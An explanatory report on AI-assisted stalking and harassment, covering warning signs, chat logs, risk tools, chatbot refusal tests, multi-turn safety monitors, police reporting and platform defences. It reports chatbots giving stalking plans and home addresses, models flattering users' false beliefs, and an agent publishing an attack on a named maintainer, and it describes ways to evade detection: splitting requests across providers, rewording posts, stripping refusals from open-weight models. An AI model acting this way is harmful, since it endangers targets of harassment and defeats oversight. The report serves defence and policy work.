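- **Watching in person.** Neighbours, cameras or parking tickets may place him in the target's street.
- **Weapons.** Buying one, or practising with it, usually costs money and leaves a record.
- **Private knowledge.** An agent can find many people's home addresses for a few dollars, so knowing an address proves little. Mentioning the new curtains in her bedroom is more worrying, provided that she hasn't posted a picture of them.
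- **Losses.** A stalker who has just lost a job, a home or a marriage has less to hold him back.

Most of the evidence on losses comes from looking back at attackers' lives. Brooks and Barry-Walsh cite a study that found active shooters had experienced an average of 3.6 stressful life events in the year before the attack. Meloy adds that in some cases a loss seems to have determined when a person carried out an attack they had been considering for months, but he describes this as anecdotal. Many people lose a job and a marriage in the same year without harming anybody, so a loss is most informative when an assessor already has another reason for concern.

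Brooks and Barry-Walsh describe a case with visible losses but no letters. Luke Lambert's mother died in 2018. He ran short of money, lived in his car, crashed it and became homeless. In May 2021 a supermarket in Dunedin, New Zealand, declined his bank card when he tried to buy beer, and he told an associate that "someone is going to get it". Soon afterwards he went back, took knives from the shelves and attacked four people. All four survived. Because he took the knives from the shop, a search for weapon purchases would have found nothing. His remark is an example of leakage, the disclosure to a third party of an intention to harm someone.

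### Chat logs and instructions to agents

Leakage now also happens in conversations with chatbots, where no associate hears it. The threat assessors interviewed by Mother Jones think chatbots may reveal more warning signs than social media did, but usually only the AI company can see them. A teenager in Finland who stabbed three girls at his school had made hundreds of ChatGPT queries over nearly four months to prepare. According to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), Matthew Livelsberger, the soldier who blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas in 2025, had asked ChatGPT about explosive material five days earlier. He also asked where to get supplies on his route from Colorado to Nevada and which phones he could activate without giving personal information. His questions combined preparation, travel and concealment, but police received the log only after the explosion.

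Logs could also restore some of the information about effort that is lost when a model writes the letters, because they separate what the person typed from what the model produced. Forty letters from a single request suggest little commitment. If the sender revised each letter through a dozen requests, mostly at three in the morning, an assessor should worry about him almost as much as if he had written them by hand.

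An operator's instructions to an agent may reveal even more. An instruction to post an insult every day suggests malice, but not that the operator will approach the target. An instruction to report when the target leaves for work is much more alarming, although it may produce no messages to her. How often the operator checks the agent's reports also matters. The curt replies from MJ Rathbun's operator fit inattention better than fixation.

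Nobody has yet tested whether anything in a chat log predicts approach. The known cases came to light because of an attack or an investigation, so they can't show how many harmless people ask similar questions. A Mother Jones reporter asked ChatGPT how to keep a rifle running reliably and received detailed advice, but a sport shooter could ask the same question. An assessor may also find no log if the stalker ran an open-weight model on his own computer and deleted the files.

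### How well structured assessment works

Specialists usually judge a stalker on more than his messages. Many use the Stalking Risk Profile, a set of guidelines first presented in *Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation*. The assessor identifies the stalker's motive, rates between 32 and 40 risk factors, and then judges whether the risk is low, moderate or high. The assessor makes separate judgements for violence, continued stalking, a return to the same victim and stalking somebody new.

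*The Predictive Validity of the Stalking Risk Profile in Everyday Practice* (*Criminal Justice and Behavior*, 2026) examined how accurate these judgements were at a clinic in Melbourne. Fifty-one clinicians had assessed 217 people between 2012 and 2016, and the researchers checked police charges for up to four years afterwards, excluding time in prison. About a quarter of the 217 faced new charges for stalking or a similar pattern of offences.

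The judgements about violence did best. Everybody who went on to be violent towards the same victim had been rated moderate or high. But only around one person in twenty was violent, and about half of the others had also been rated moderate or high, so roughly nine in ten of the people with those ratings faced no charge for such violence. The rating was still useful for deciding whom to supervise, because in each of the first three years that group had twice the average rate of violence. With so few violent cases, one or two more could have changed the result considerably.

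Clinicians' judgements about whether a stalker would return to the same victim also worked reasonably well, but their judgements about whether current stalking would persist did not reliably separate those who continued from those who stopped. This is possibly because a high rating brought closer supervision, which prevented some of the stalking the clinicians predicted. Police charges also miss a great deal of stalking, so some predictions that looked like false alarms were probably correct.

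Earlier tests of the guidelines found moderate accuracy. One of them, *An Examination of Predictive Validity and Change in Risk Factors for Stalking*, covered 86 forensic patients in Canada. It also reviewed research on the main rival tool, the SAM, and reported that assessors agreed fairly well on groups of risk factors but less well on the overall rating.

All of the Melbourne assessments took place before ChatGPT existed, and only 25 of the 217 people were resentful stalkers, so the study provides little direct evidence about AI-driven grievance campaigns. The guidelines should still work better than a count of letters when messages take little effort to send, because clinicians normally interviewed the stalker, read his criminal record and spoke to people who knew him. If an anonymous agent sends the messages, clinicians can't do any of this until somebody has identified the operator.

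### When one person looks like a group

A large volume of messages that took little effort to produce can also make a victim harder to believe. Some people tell the police that a large, organised group is stalking them. Sheridan, James and Roth (2020), in *The Phenomenology of Group Stalking (‘Gang-Stalking’)*, report that 128 of 1,040 self-described stalking victims in an earlier survey (12.3%) made such a complaint. Sheridan and James analysed that survey in 2015 and concluded that these complaints were generally delusional. An officer who hears that dozens of strangers are working together against one woman therefore has some reason to suspect that she is ill.

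It was reasonable to suspect a delusion when someone reported harassment by dozens of people, because such harassment used to require dozens of people. One operator can now run forty accounts that write in different styles, answer each other and post at all hours. James Florence's chatbots drew in real strangers, and if the woman he impersonated had described their messages before anyone knew the cause, she would have sounded much like someone with a delusion. Sheridan and colleagues note that even before AI, lone stalkers occasionally recruited other people, usually without those people realizing it.

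A few real cases could make the old rule of thumb, that complaints of group stalking are delusional, much less reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98 of every 100 such complaints are delusional. An officer who dismisses them all is wrong in one case out of 50. If AI-driven campaigns add ten real complaints to every 100, then 12 of the 110 are real, and the officer is wrong in about one case out of nine.

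An assessor can learn more from the details of a complaint than from the number of supposed stalkers. Sheridan and colleagues analysed 50 accounts of group stalking published online. Of these, 94% described being followed or watched in person, and 40% mentioned mind control or something similar. Software can't follow someone in person, and neither an AI agent nor a gang can put thoughts into someone's head. But 38% of the accounts mentioned hacking and 34% mentioned slander or gossip, and one person with an AI agent could be responsible for both.

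The lack of a suspect has also become a less useful sign of delusion. Most ordinary victims know who is stalking them, but only 20 of the 50 writers gave a reason for the stalking, and none of those 20 blamed a named person. The target of an anonymous AI agent may have no suspect either, so police and researchers could mistake a real victim for a deluded one. The British helpline study left out callers who seemed deluded, and a similar study today might exclude some victims of AI-driven campaigns.

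Believing every complaint would also cause harm. People with these delusions are often severely distressed, and a promise to catch the gang could strengthen the belief. Serious violence by them appears to be rare, but Sheridan and colleagues cite four men who believed that groups were stalking them and who killed 28 people between them. A woman who is deluded about the helicopters may still be right about the forty accounts. An officer can check the accounts before forming a view of her mental health, starting with the saved messages and each account's creation date.

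## What AI developers can refuse, detect and report

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him write to a hospital about a surgeon he believes damaged his hand. Many people write such letters, some have a good case, and a chatbot that refused to help would fail them all. Eleven months later he makes the same request in almost the same words, but it is his fortieth about her. The early letters went to the hospital and the medical regulator, which could have investigated his complaint or compensated him. The recent ones went to her running club, her daughter's school and the hospital that has just hired her. Someone who read only the latest request would see nothing wrong with it.

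Much of what stalkers do, such as searching for a person, writing to them and complaining about them, is usually lawful and very common. These acts become stalking through repetition and their effect on the target, so a developer that judges each request separately will miss most harassment campaigns.

Counting requests doesn't distinguish harassers from victims either. A woman whose former husband is stalking her might also ask for forty letters about one person, addressed to the police, her landlord, a court and her daughter's school. She wants the recipients to help keep him away from her, whereas the man with the injured hand wants people to turn against the surgeon. To stop him without denying her help, a developer has to work out what the letters are for from the user's account alone.

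### Usage rules and refusals

The large developers' usage rules forbid harassment. They don't prevent it by themselves, but they let a company close an account without showing that the user broke the law, which helps when each act was lawful.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, with mixed results. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models complied fully or partly with 21% of harmful requests. The rate ranged from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-32B. The models withheld help from 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialised advice, perhaps because requests for advice look more like ordinary questions. A request for a letter of complaint looks even more ordinary, so models may be less likely to refuse it.

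Separate figures for harassment are harder to find. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, gives the updated GPT-5 a score of 0.706 out of 1 for harassment and threats, up from 0.653 two months earlier. Its score for personal data was 0.908. OpenAI built the test from cases that its models had been handling badly, so the scores don't show how often the model fails on ordinary requests. They suggest that harassment was among its weaker areas, although the cases in each category may not have been equally hard.

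Newer models have not improved steadily. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 still answered single harmful requests harmlessly at a high rate and rarely refused harmless ones. Two months later, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models had. Anthropic also tests models in longer conversations about tracking and surveillance, which come closer to stalking than single requests do. When it updated these tests for Claude Sonnet 5 in June, it reported that the model performed similarly overall to its predecessor but tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation.

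Chatbots often refuse to give out an address but will say where to find one. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", without naming anybody, and all four refused. When he asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could look, both told him, and Gemini named particular people-search sites. Grok did worse in the Futurism test described earlier. According to Sherman, it gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 private people.

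Sherman puts much of the blame on the data brokers who sell the addresses. As long as they sell them, a determined person can find an address without a chatbot. Refusals should be more effective against people acting on impulse, who may not know that data broker sites exist.

Some differences between chatbots come from their developers' choices. Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* describes tests from December 2025 in which Grok produced a detailed plan for stalking a former partner, while ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined the same prompts. The request was unusually blunt, and Dupré points out that few stalkers would describe themselves as stalkers. But since the other four chatbots declined it, Grok's developer could presumably have trained Grok to decline it too.

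In October 2026, Mehrotra warned in *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* that chatbots could help stalkers spy on victims. The warning almost certainly draws on *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots made for victims of domestic abuse, Ruth and Aimee. The study's 193 questions came from research papers and online forums, and 54 seemed to be from would-be abusers, such as people looking for spyware that works on a partner's phone.

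All four chatbots gave some answers that could help an abuser, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of such questions. The researchers seem to have checked only six of these questions for each chatbot other than GPT-4o, so two-thirds may mean four out of six. The prompt for GPT-4o described the user as a victim of abuse who wanted to stay safe, which made a suspicious question look more innocent. Both general-purpose models were more than a year old when the news reports appeared.

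The same study shows why developers can't refuse every question about spyware. The other 139 questions were about problems that victims face, and a woman who suspects that her partner has put spyware on her phone needs to know how it works to find it. Parental-control apps are also hard to distinguish from spyware, because they can do much the same things and differ mainly in who has consented. Experts judged 86% of the chatbots' answers to genuine victims' questions inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect, and broader refusals would have left those victims with even less help.

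AI models also refuse less reliably over a series of requests than for a single one, as Talokar, Tarun and colleagues found in *Helpful to a Fault* (2026).

### Training chatbots to disagree

A chatbot can refuse every dangerous request and still strengthen a user's grievance by agreeing with it. Malwarebytes' *Asking AI for personal advice is a bad idea, Stanford study shows* (2026) describes a test of 11 major models on personal advice, partly using questions from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models endorsed even dangerous decisions.

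A model that agrees with a user's false belief can also help them act on it. In another test that Dupré describes, reporters told Grok that a world-famous singer was their girlfriend and had been ignoring them. Grok agreed and said the singer would get in touch after her tour. When they asked how to surprise her in person, it suggested hotels where she appeared to be staying. An intimacy-seeking stalker with the same belief would have been encouraged and told where he might find her. A model that had questioned the relationship would have had an obvious reason not to suggest the hotels.

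A chatbot can refuse to help plan an attack without trying to dissuade the user. ASIS International describes tests in which researchers posed as people planning violent attacks. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused to help in more than half of their responses, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of its responses. A threat assessor told Mother Jones that young attackers in particular are often deeply ambivalent, and that someone should ask them what is wrong and urge them to tell an adult. He thought ChatGPT's stock sentences about safety did nothing to address this ambivalence, and knew of no evidence that any chatbot could yet respond adequately.

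Developers could test for one-sided agreement by describing the same quarrel to a model twice, once from each person's side. If the model sides with the narrator both times, it is flattering at least one of them. However, a model trained to doubt its users might dismiss a real threat. A woman who writes that her former husband knows where she has been every day this week may sound paranoid even if there is a tracker in her car. A chatbot can't verify this, but it could suggest ways for her to check without confirming or dismissing her fear. That would also be a reasonable answer if she were mistaken.

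### Detecting a pattern across many requests

To notice that a user is asking for a fortieth letter to the same person, a developer needs a system that keeps track of earlier requests. HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot* argues that detection should follow how a user's behaviour escalates across conversations instead of flagging single violations. Its author sells a detection product and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning fits stalking well.

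Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, built a monitor that adds up small signs of risk. As an AI agent works, its model turns everything it has read so far into a long list of numbers, which researchers call its internal state. The researchers compared harmful and harmless tasks to find a direction, $u$, in which the state tends to move when a task is becoming harmful. If $h_i$ is the state before step $i$ and $h_{i+1}$ the state after it, the monitor keeps the running total

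$$A_t = \sum_{i \le t} (h_{i+1}-h_i)\cdot u$$

and raises an alarm when $A_t$ passes a threshold. One large movement can set it off, and so can many small ones.

The monitor's first version worked badly because harmless steps also moved the state slightly in the same direction, which added up over a long task. On a benchmark where only about a quarter of the steps were harmful, it caught between 7% and 40% of attacks, depending on the model. After the researchers removed the movement typical of ordinary work, it caught 60% to 85% without any false alarms. On a second benchmark, where every step contributed to the harm, the improved monitor caught every attack but also flagged 12% of harmless tasks on average. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system adds a warning to what the agent reads. This cut the share of successful attacks from 97% to 52% on the first benchmark and from 84% to 25%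 on the second.

A monitor of a user's whole history would face the same difficulty with ordinary activity. If every angry message adds a little suspicion and nothing reduces it, the monitor will eventually flag anyone who uses a chatbot long enough, starting with solicitors, trade-union officials and people going through a divorce. The monitor therefore has to compare each user with other people who write a great deal for ordinary reasons. Wang and colleagues monitored single tasks on fairly small models, so their results don't show how well the method would work over a year of a user's conversations.

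OpenAI has taken steps in this direction, mainly against hacking. *Path to Astra* describes safeguards for GPT-6 Astra that consider context from other conversations and treat higher-risk accounts more cautiously. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. The surgeon's case fits that description fairly well, but a general improvement may not extend to letters of complaint, where even the context can look innocent.

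Anthropic also has a team that looks for misuse after it has happened. The *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, fraud and influence campaigns. Harassment of private individuals is not one of the seven, although some of it could fall under surveillance. Such teams probably find organised groups more easily than lone stalkers, because a group tends to leave similar traces in many accounts.

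To detect stalking, a system could group a user's requests by the person they concern. Forty letters about one surgeon deserve a closer look than forty about different companies, which suggest a fussy consumer. Scrutiny is especially warranted if the recipients have changed from people who could settle the complaint to people who could only embarrass the surgeon, or if the user has begun asking where she is. The chatbot could then stop writing about her but still help the user with his tax return, which would harm him much less than a ban if the system were wrong about him.

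### Limiting what agents publish

A developer could also make its agents get their operator's approval before they publish anything critical about a named private person. The matplotlib agent's operator might then have stopped its article about Shambaugh. If the operator had approved it, there would be a record of the approval, and nobody would have to guess how far the agent acted alone.

Such a rule works only if the operator reads the request. An operator who answers every question with "you respond, dont ask me" would probably approve an attack too, so the rule should not allow blanket permission in advance. Developers would also have to decide who counts as a private person. A volunteer who maintains free software used by millions has some public role, and so does a landlord with two hundred flats. Applying the rule to everybody except politicians and celebrities would delay some honest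 reviews and local reporting by the minute it takes to read a draft. That seems a minor drawback, particularly as people could still publish whatever they approve.

The limit has to be in the model or in a service the developer runs. If it is only in the software that connects the model to a blog, and that software is free to modify, the operator can remove it.

### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

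In early 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in Canada. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier after noticing how much the shooter wrote about gun violence, but had not told the police. Victims and their families sued the company in April, alleging that it knew the shooter was planning the attack and decided after a "contentious internal debate" not to warn anyone. OpenAI has confirmed the ban and the decision not to report, but did not respond to Mother Jones about the specific allegations.

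HSToday attributes the failure to the lack of any framework for passing a platform's warning to the authorities. That seems overstated, because OpenAI had already contacted the police about other users. In April 2025 it gave them the user account of the suspect in a shooting at Florida State University, although only after the attack, and it later reported Darren Zhou to the FBI. The dispute is about how much evidence should have been enough to contact the police.

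In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might refer a case to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. A teenager can write about guns for months without naming a victim or a date, and reviewers who took "imminent" literally would not have referred many such cases. The standard suits stalking even less well, because a stalker can ruin someone's life over two years without a physical attack ever being imminent.

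An OpenAI spokesperson told Mother Jones that, since the shooting, the company had improved its reporting of some concerning cases to law enforcement. The statement gave no criteria, so it's unclear whether OpenAI would report the Tumbler Ridge account to the police today. A published standard would let outsiders check, and could specify whether a named target, a known address or an existing court order lowers the threshold for reporting.

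HSToday reports that the shooter got around the account ban and returned to ChatGPT. When ChatGPT's safeguards held during the Mother Jones reporter's test, he set up a new account in about 60 seconds. A ban without a referral can therefore leave a developer knowing less about a user than before, because the user's history stays with the old account.

Any decision about whether OpenAI should report every such user should consider cases that ended without violence as well as Tumbler Ridge. Reporters seldom hear of these cases, but Mother Jones also describes a teenager in Texas who spent hours with ChatGPT on fantasies about shooting teachers and classmates. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and as far as the company knows, he has not committed any violence. He may have been harmless, or he may have been lucky enough to get help.

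### False alarms among 700 million users

Prakash and colleagues cite a figure of about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025. With so many users, even a very accurate detector would flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 100,000, or 7,000 people, will seriously hurt somebody in the coming year, and that each of them writes about it to the chatbot. Suppose also that one user in 1,000, or 700,000 people, is stalking someone with the chatbot's help, and that a detector for either group catches 90% of the people in it. The table shows what happens if the detector wrongly flags either 12% of everybody else (the average rate for Wang and colleagues' monitor on one benchmark) or 0.1%.

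| What the detector looks for | Others wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future serious violence | 12% | 6,300 | 84 million | 1 in 13,300 |
| Future serious violence | 0.1% | 6,300 | 700,000 | 1 in 112 |
| Stalking | 12% | 630,000 | 84 million | 1 in 134 |
| Stalking | 0.1% | 630,000 | 699,000 | about 1 in 2 |

The 12% false-alarm rate is even less usable than it looks, because it applies to each task separately. If false alarms were independent across tasks, a harmless user would have a 72% chance of triggering at least one over ten tasks.

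People can review the alarms before anyone calls the police. In the second row, reviewing about 706,000 alarms at ten minutes each would keep roughly 59 reviewers busy for a year, which a large company can afford. If the reviewers reported 80% of the flagged users who were truly dangerous and dismissed 98% of the others, they would report about 5,000 dangerous people and 14,000 harmless ones. Nearly three-quarters of the reports would still concern harmless people, and almost 2,000 dangerous users would go unreported. Real reviewers might do worse, since they would read the same conversations that the detector misclassified.

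Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a report. If a trained officer makes a friendly visit, 5,000 useful visits might justify 14,000 unnecessary ones. If armed police arrive at the home of a frightened or psychotic man, some visits could cause deaths that would not otherwise have happened.

Stalking is easier to detect than future violence in this example because it is more common and already happening. An alarm that is right half the time is too weak for a police report, but it could justify a human review or a question about the letters' purpose. Developers can act on weaker evidence when the action is mild and easy to reverse.

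### Warnings from victims

Reports from victims could improve these odds more than a better detector would, because stalking would be common among the small group of accounts reported. Suppose people who say they are victims report 10,000 accounts, and a third of the reports are justified. Even the poor detector, with its 12% false-alarm rate, would then flag 3,000 stalkers and 800 other users, so 79% of its alarms would be right.

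A victim also knows things that the chat history can't show, such as whether a court has ordered her harasser to leave her alone, whether he has been to her house, and whether the affair he describes ever took place. But letting victims report harassment helps only if somebody acts on the reports. OpenAI called Jane Doe's report about her former boyfriend extremely serious, but by her account it did nothing further.

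A useful reporting channel would at least preserve the user's chat records, send the report to a trained reviewer and tell the victim what the company had decided. It could also tell her if a banned user seemed to have returned, which Doe asked for in court. The company could do all of this without showing her the user's conversations.

Many victims could not use the channel because they don't know which company's model is involved. Doe knew because her former boyfriend wrote to her about ChatGPT. Someone who receives anonymous messages may not know that software generated them. A victim who suspects this would still have to report the same campaign to half a dozen developers, hoping that one could match it to an account.

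Stalkers would also use the reporting channel. A man who has already made false reports about his former wife to social services could report her to OpenAI as well. Her chat history might seem to support him, since it could contain months of messages about him. A reviewer should therefore look at what each of them asked the AI for, and a company should not close an account because of one report unless the conversations support it.

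### Privacy and free speech

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and some will stop if they think a reviewer might read their messages. Those who stop may include the people developers most want to reach. A man frightened by his own thoughts about his former wife might ask a chatbot for help, but not if he expects the police to come as a result. He would lose a chance to calm down, and nobody else would learn that he was dangerous.

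A narrow rule would answer part of this objection. If a company reports only users who name a target and also reveal a plan or an approach to that person, and says so publicly, someone who only admits to an ugly thought has little to fear. The company could also publish how many users it reported each year and how many of those reports the police found useful. But a frightened person may not read the rule, so some loss of candour seems unavoidable.

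Detecting a pattern also requires storing past conversations. Hackers can steal them, lawyers can demand them, and an abusive husband who knows his wife's password can read them. A developer could reduce the danger by keeping only a risk score and deleting the text, but then a user who wanted to challenge the score would have no evidence, and neither would a reviewer who suspected it was wrong. Keeping the text for a limited time, and only for accounts that have already been flagged, is probably the better compromise.

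The free-speech objection is hardest to dismiss for complaints, because persistent complainers are sometimes right. Hundreds of British sub-postmasters were convicted of theft or false accounting, and some insisted for years that the Post Office's faulty software was to blame before the courts agreed. An account-level detector could have flagged them as a group of obsessive people with a fixed belief about one institution, and a chatbot that refused to write yet another letter for them would have helped the Post Office.

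Companies can reply that nobody has a right to a chatbot's help with writing. In the United States, the constitutional protection of free speech restrains the government, not private firms, and a user whose chatbot refuses can still write the letter himself. This reply is fairly good for one company applying its own rules. It is weaker if most people come to depend on a few chatbots to deal with officials. It is also weaker if a law requires developers to search for suspicious users, because the government would then be indirectly deciding whose complaints get written.

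Much of the conflict disappears if the detector treats institutions and individuals differently. Forty letters to a regulator about a company's accounts are a campaign, but forty letters about one employee to her neighbours, her club and her child's school have little to do with correcting a mistake. Some cases would remain difficult, such as a complaint about a doctor who really is dangerous. The chatbot could then keep helping with letters to the regulator, but not with letters to the school of the doctor's child.

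### Open-weight models and divided work

Account-level measures don't apply to an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it outside the developer's supervision. The developer has no account to close, can't review the requests, and can't warn anybody. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that people may use the open models in ways the company did not intend.

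The refusals that developers train into open-weight models still work at first. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the models that complied least and most were both open-weight, so openness alone doesn't determine how a model responds. But a person who controls a model can retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer can't take back a copy. Commercial models' lead in difficult work also gives little protection, because writing a harassing letter doesn't require the best model available.

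The other measures still have some use despite open-weight models, because most people won't go to the trouble of running one. Someone with a moderate grievance may give up if a chatbot refuses and the alternative takes a weekend to set up, though the most fixated stalkers probably won't.

Operators can also split a campaign among companies, much as the matplotlib agent's operator split the agent's work among several providers. If the man with the injured hand divided his forty letters evenly among four chatbots, each developer would see only ten, which is not unusual for someone with a real injury.

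Developers could close this gap by sharing warnings about particular users. Anthropic already shares intelligence about misuse with authorities and industry partners where it considers this appropriate. Sharing works well against criminal groups that attack many companies at once, but a common list of suspected stalkers would also spread each company's mistakes. If one developer misread the woman's forty letters about her former husband, she could lose access to every developer's models in the same week.

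## What platforms and search engines can do

A harasser who splits the work among several chatbots may hide the campaign from their developers, but a campaign meant to damage a surgeon's reputation still has to reach an audience. If the man with the injured hand publishes his accusations as reviews and posts, the operators of the site that hosts them and of any search engine that indexes them can see many of them together.

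Moderators and their software mostly judge one post at a time, against rules on threats, slurs or private information. Suppose 12 new accounts each write that the same surgeon rushed their operation and was rude afterwards. Review sites exist to publish such remarks, and none of the 12 breaks a rule. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) describes the same difficulty in political discussions, where each AI-written message looks genuine and the influence is visible only when the messages are viewed together.

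### Counting from the recipient's side

A platform could instead keep a count for each person of how many new accounts are writing to or about her, and how similar their claims are. Suppose the surgeon's public page normally attracts comments from two accounts a week that are less than a month old. If such comments arrive independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ a week, the chance of hearing from $k$ or more new accounts in one week is

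$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i}{i!}$$

With $\lambda = 2$ and $k = 12$, that would happen in about one week in 700,000, so 12 new accounts in a week would be well worth checking.

An operator could avoid this alarm by adding only one new account a week, because three newcomers instead of two is within normal variation. Over a year, though, the surgeon would hear from about 156 new accounts instead of 104, which is five standard deviations above normal. A yearly count can therefore reveal a slow campaign that a weekly count misses, provided that nothing else, such as a busier practice, has raised the number.

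Comments don't really arrive independently, though. A person whose video spreads widely will hear from hundreds of strangers in a day. The count can show that something unusual is happening to her, but not whether one person is behind it.

Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2024) tested more elaborate versions of this idea in *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*. They trained one model to recognise Twitter posts targeted by coordinated replies, and another to identify the attacking accounts among those that replied. They scored each model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen attacked post or attacking account above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The first model scored 0.88 and the second 0.97. Most of the targets were politicians, officials, journalists and news organisations, so the scores may not hold for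 a private person who gets only a few replies a week.

Counting hostile replies alone is a poor way to measure harassment. Wang, Umashankar and colleagues (2025), in *The Chilling*, sorted replies to journalists into attacks, support and neutral remarks, using each reply's wording and its place in the conversation. About a third of the attackers and supporters ended up attacking each other, so a count of angry replies would include many from people defending the journalist. Journalists also tended to wait longer before posting again after an attack, so by the time a slow platform acts, the target may already be posting less.

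Women's professional tennis has the most practical experience of monitoring abuse on behalf of its targets. According to ITF (2025), a service called Threat Matrix has scanned the major platforms for abuse of players since January 2024, using AI and human analysts, some of them experts in fixated threat assessment. Abuse was concentrated in the first season, when 97 accounts sent 23% of the abusive messages and five players received more than a quarter, according to *Five WTA players receive more than a quarter of all online abuse*.

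WTA (2026) reports that in 2025 the service got 66% of serious abuse removed and referred 35 accounts to law enforcement. It also reports that 89% of the accounts responsible for serious abuse in 2024 did not reappear. This may not mean that the people behind them were deterred, because they may have switched to other accounts. Hiru News reports that the 35 accounts referred to law enforcement belonged to 12 people, or about three accounts each. The number of abusive posts, more than 12,000, was also similar to the year before.

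### Limits on strangers and new accounts

Blocking and reporting only work after the target has seen the abuse, often repeatedly, as Ms. Magazine's *What If Social Media Filtered Abuse Like It Filters Spam?* (2025) points out. Limits on contact take effect earlier. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, urges platforms in *Tech firms must up their game to tackle online harms* (2025) to cap how many posts a user can make in a given period and to impose timeouts on people who repeatedly use a platform to target somebody.

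A cap on messages to strangers works well against a flood. If a new account can send three a day, an operator who wants to send 60 needs 20 accounts. On platforms that check identity, those accounts would cost $1,400 at $70 per bought identity, the low end of what scam workers described. But a cap doesn't stop an agent that sends one carefully written message a day, which is enough to frighten somebody.

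The target can also decide whom to hear from. Consumer Reports' *New Report* describes a proposal, made jointly with the writers' organisation PEN America, to treat abuse like spam. Software would move suspicious messages into a separate folder, which the user could open later or ask someone she trusts to read. Delegation matters particularly for stalking victims, because somebody should check the messages for evidence but the victim need not do it herself. A message that mentions the new curtains in her bedroom, for example, may be the most important evidence in the case.

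Filters like these would probably fail first on polite messages. Software trained to recognise insults may let through a courteous note asking how the target's daughter is settling in at school, and a language model can write such notes on request. A filter based on the sender's history, such as whether the account is new and whether the target has ever written to it, doesn't depend on the wording.

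Strict limits on new accounts would hurt some of the people they are supposed to protect. A woman who has fled a violent husband may well have just opened an account under another name, and so may a nurse who wants to tell a journalist about a dangerous ward. Letting each user choose how much contact to accept from new accounts therefore seems better than restricting those accounts everywhere. Neither approach helps when the harasser writes about the target instead of contacting them, as MJ Rathbun did.

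### Blocking and reporting in bulk

A target who faces forty accounts needs a way to deal with them together. Ofcom's guidance suggests tools that let users block or mute many accounts at once, and others that let them submit several reports together and track the outcomes. Friends or support groups could also share lists of accounts to block. A reviewer who received all forty reports in one file would be more likely to notice that the accounts made the same accusation than forty reviewers who received one report each.

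An agent can open a new account after every block, so the target may have to block it again every week. Survivors on a panel run by the domestic abuse charity Refuge advised on the guidance and stressed the need to stop abusers from setting up multiple anonymous accounts. Refuge also complains that much of the guidance deals with harm that has already happened.

Stalkers can also misuse bulk reporting. Chinese staff used a platform's safety system against the dissident Hui Bo by filing thousands of complaints about him, and a lone operator with forty accounts could try the same. A platform that suspends anyone who attracts enough reports will sometimes silence the victim, and a shared blocklist can spread one false accusation to everyone who uses it.

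Platforms could reduce the damage by counting reports from linked accounts as one report, and by giving less weight to reports from people whose earlier reports proved unfounded. A person should also look at the reported posts before the platform suspends anybody. But all three safeguards take time, and a victim receiving real threats wants a quick answer.

### Linking accounts when every message is different

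Sockpuppets are accounts that one person runs under different names. Researchers used to detect them by looking for the same text, the same links or posts sent at the same moment. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how well such methods work when a language model writes the posts. They added invented campaigns by groups of 5, 10 or 20 fake channels to real messages from up to 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, and most also published four a day that pushed a fictional claim, such as a story about a relief group that diverted aid convoys. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should find.

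| What the detector looked for | AUC against an easy campaign | AUC against a harder one |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
| Posting at the same moment | 0.95–0.97 (within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (spread over six hours) |
| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 (reworded, with distinctive names) | 0.74–0.80 (vague claims without such names) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one vague post a day) |

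Detection based on shared links worked perfectly until the campaign left the links out. An operator with a language model can easily reword posts, spread them out and drop the links, so detectors that rely on similar wording, clustered posts or shared links now catch only careless operators.

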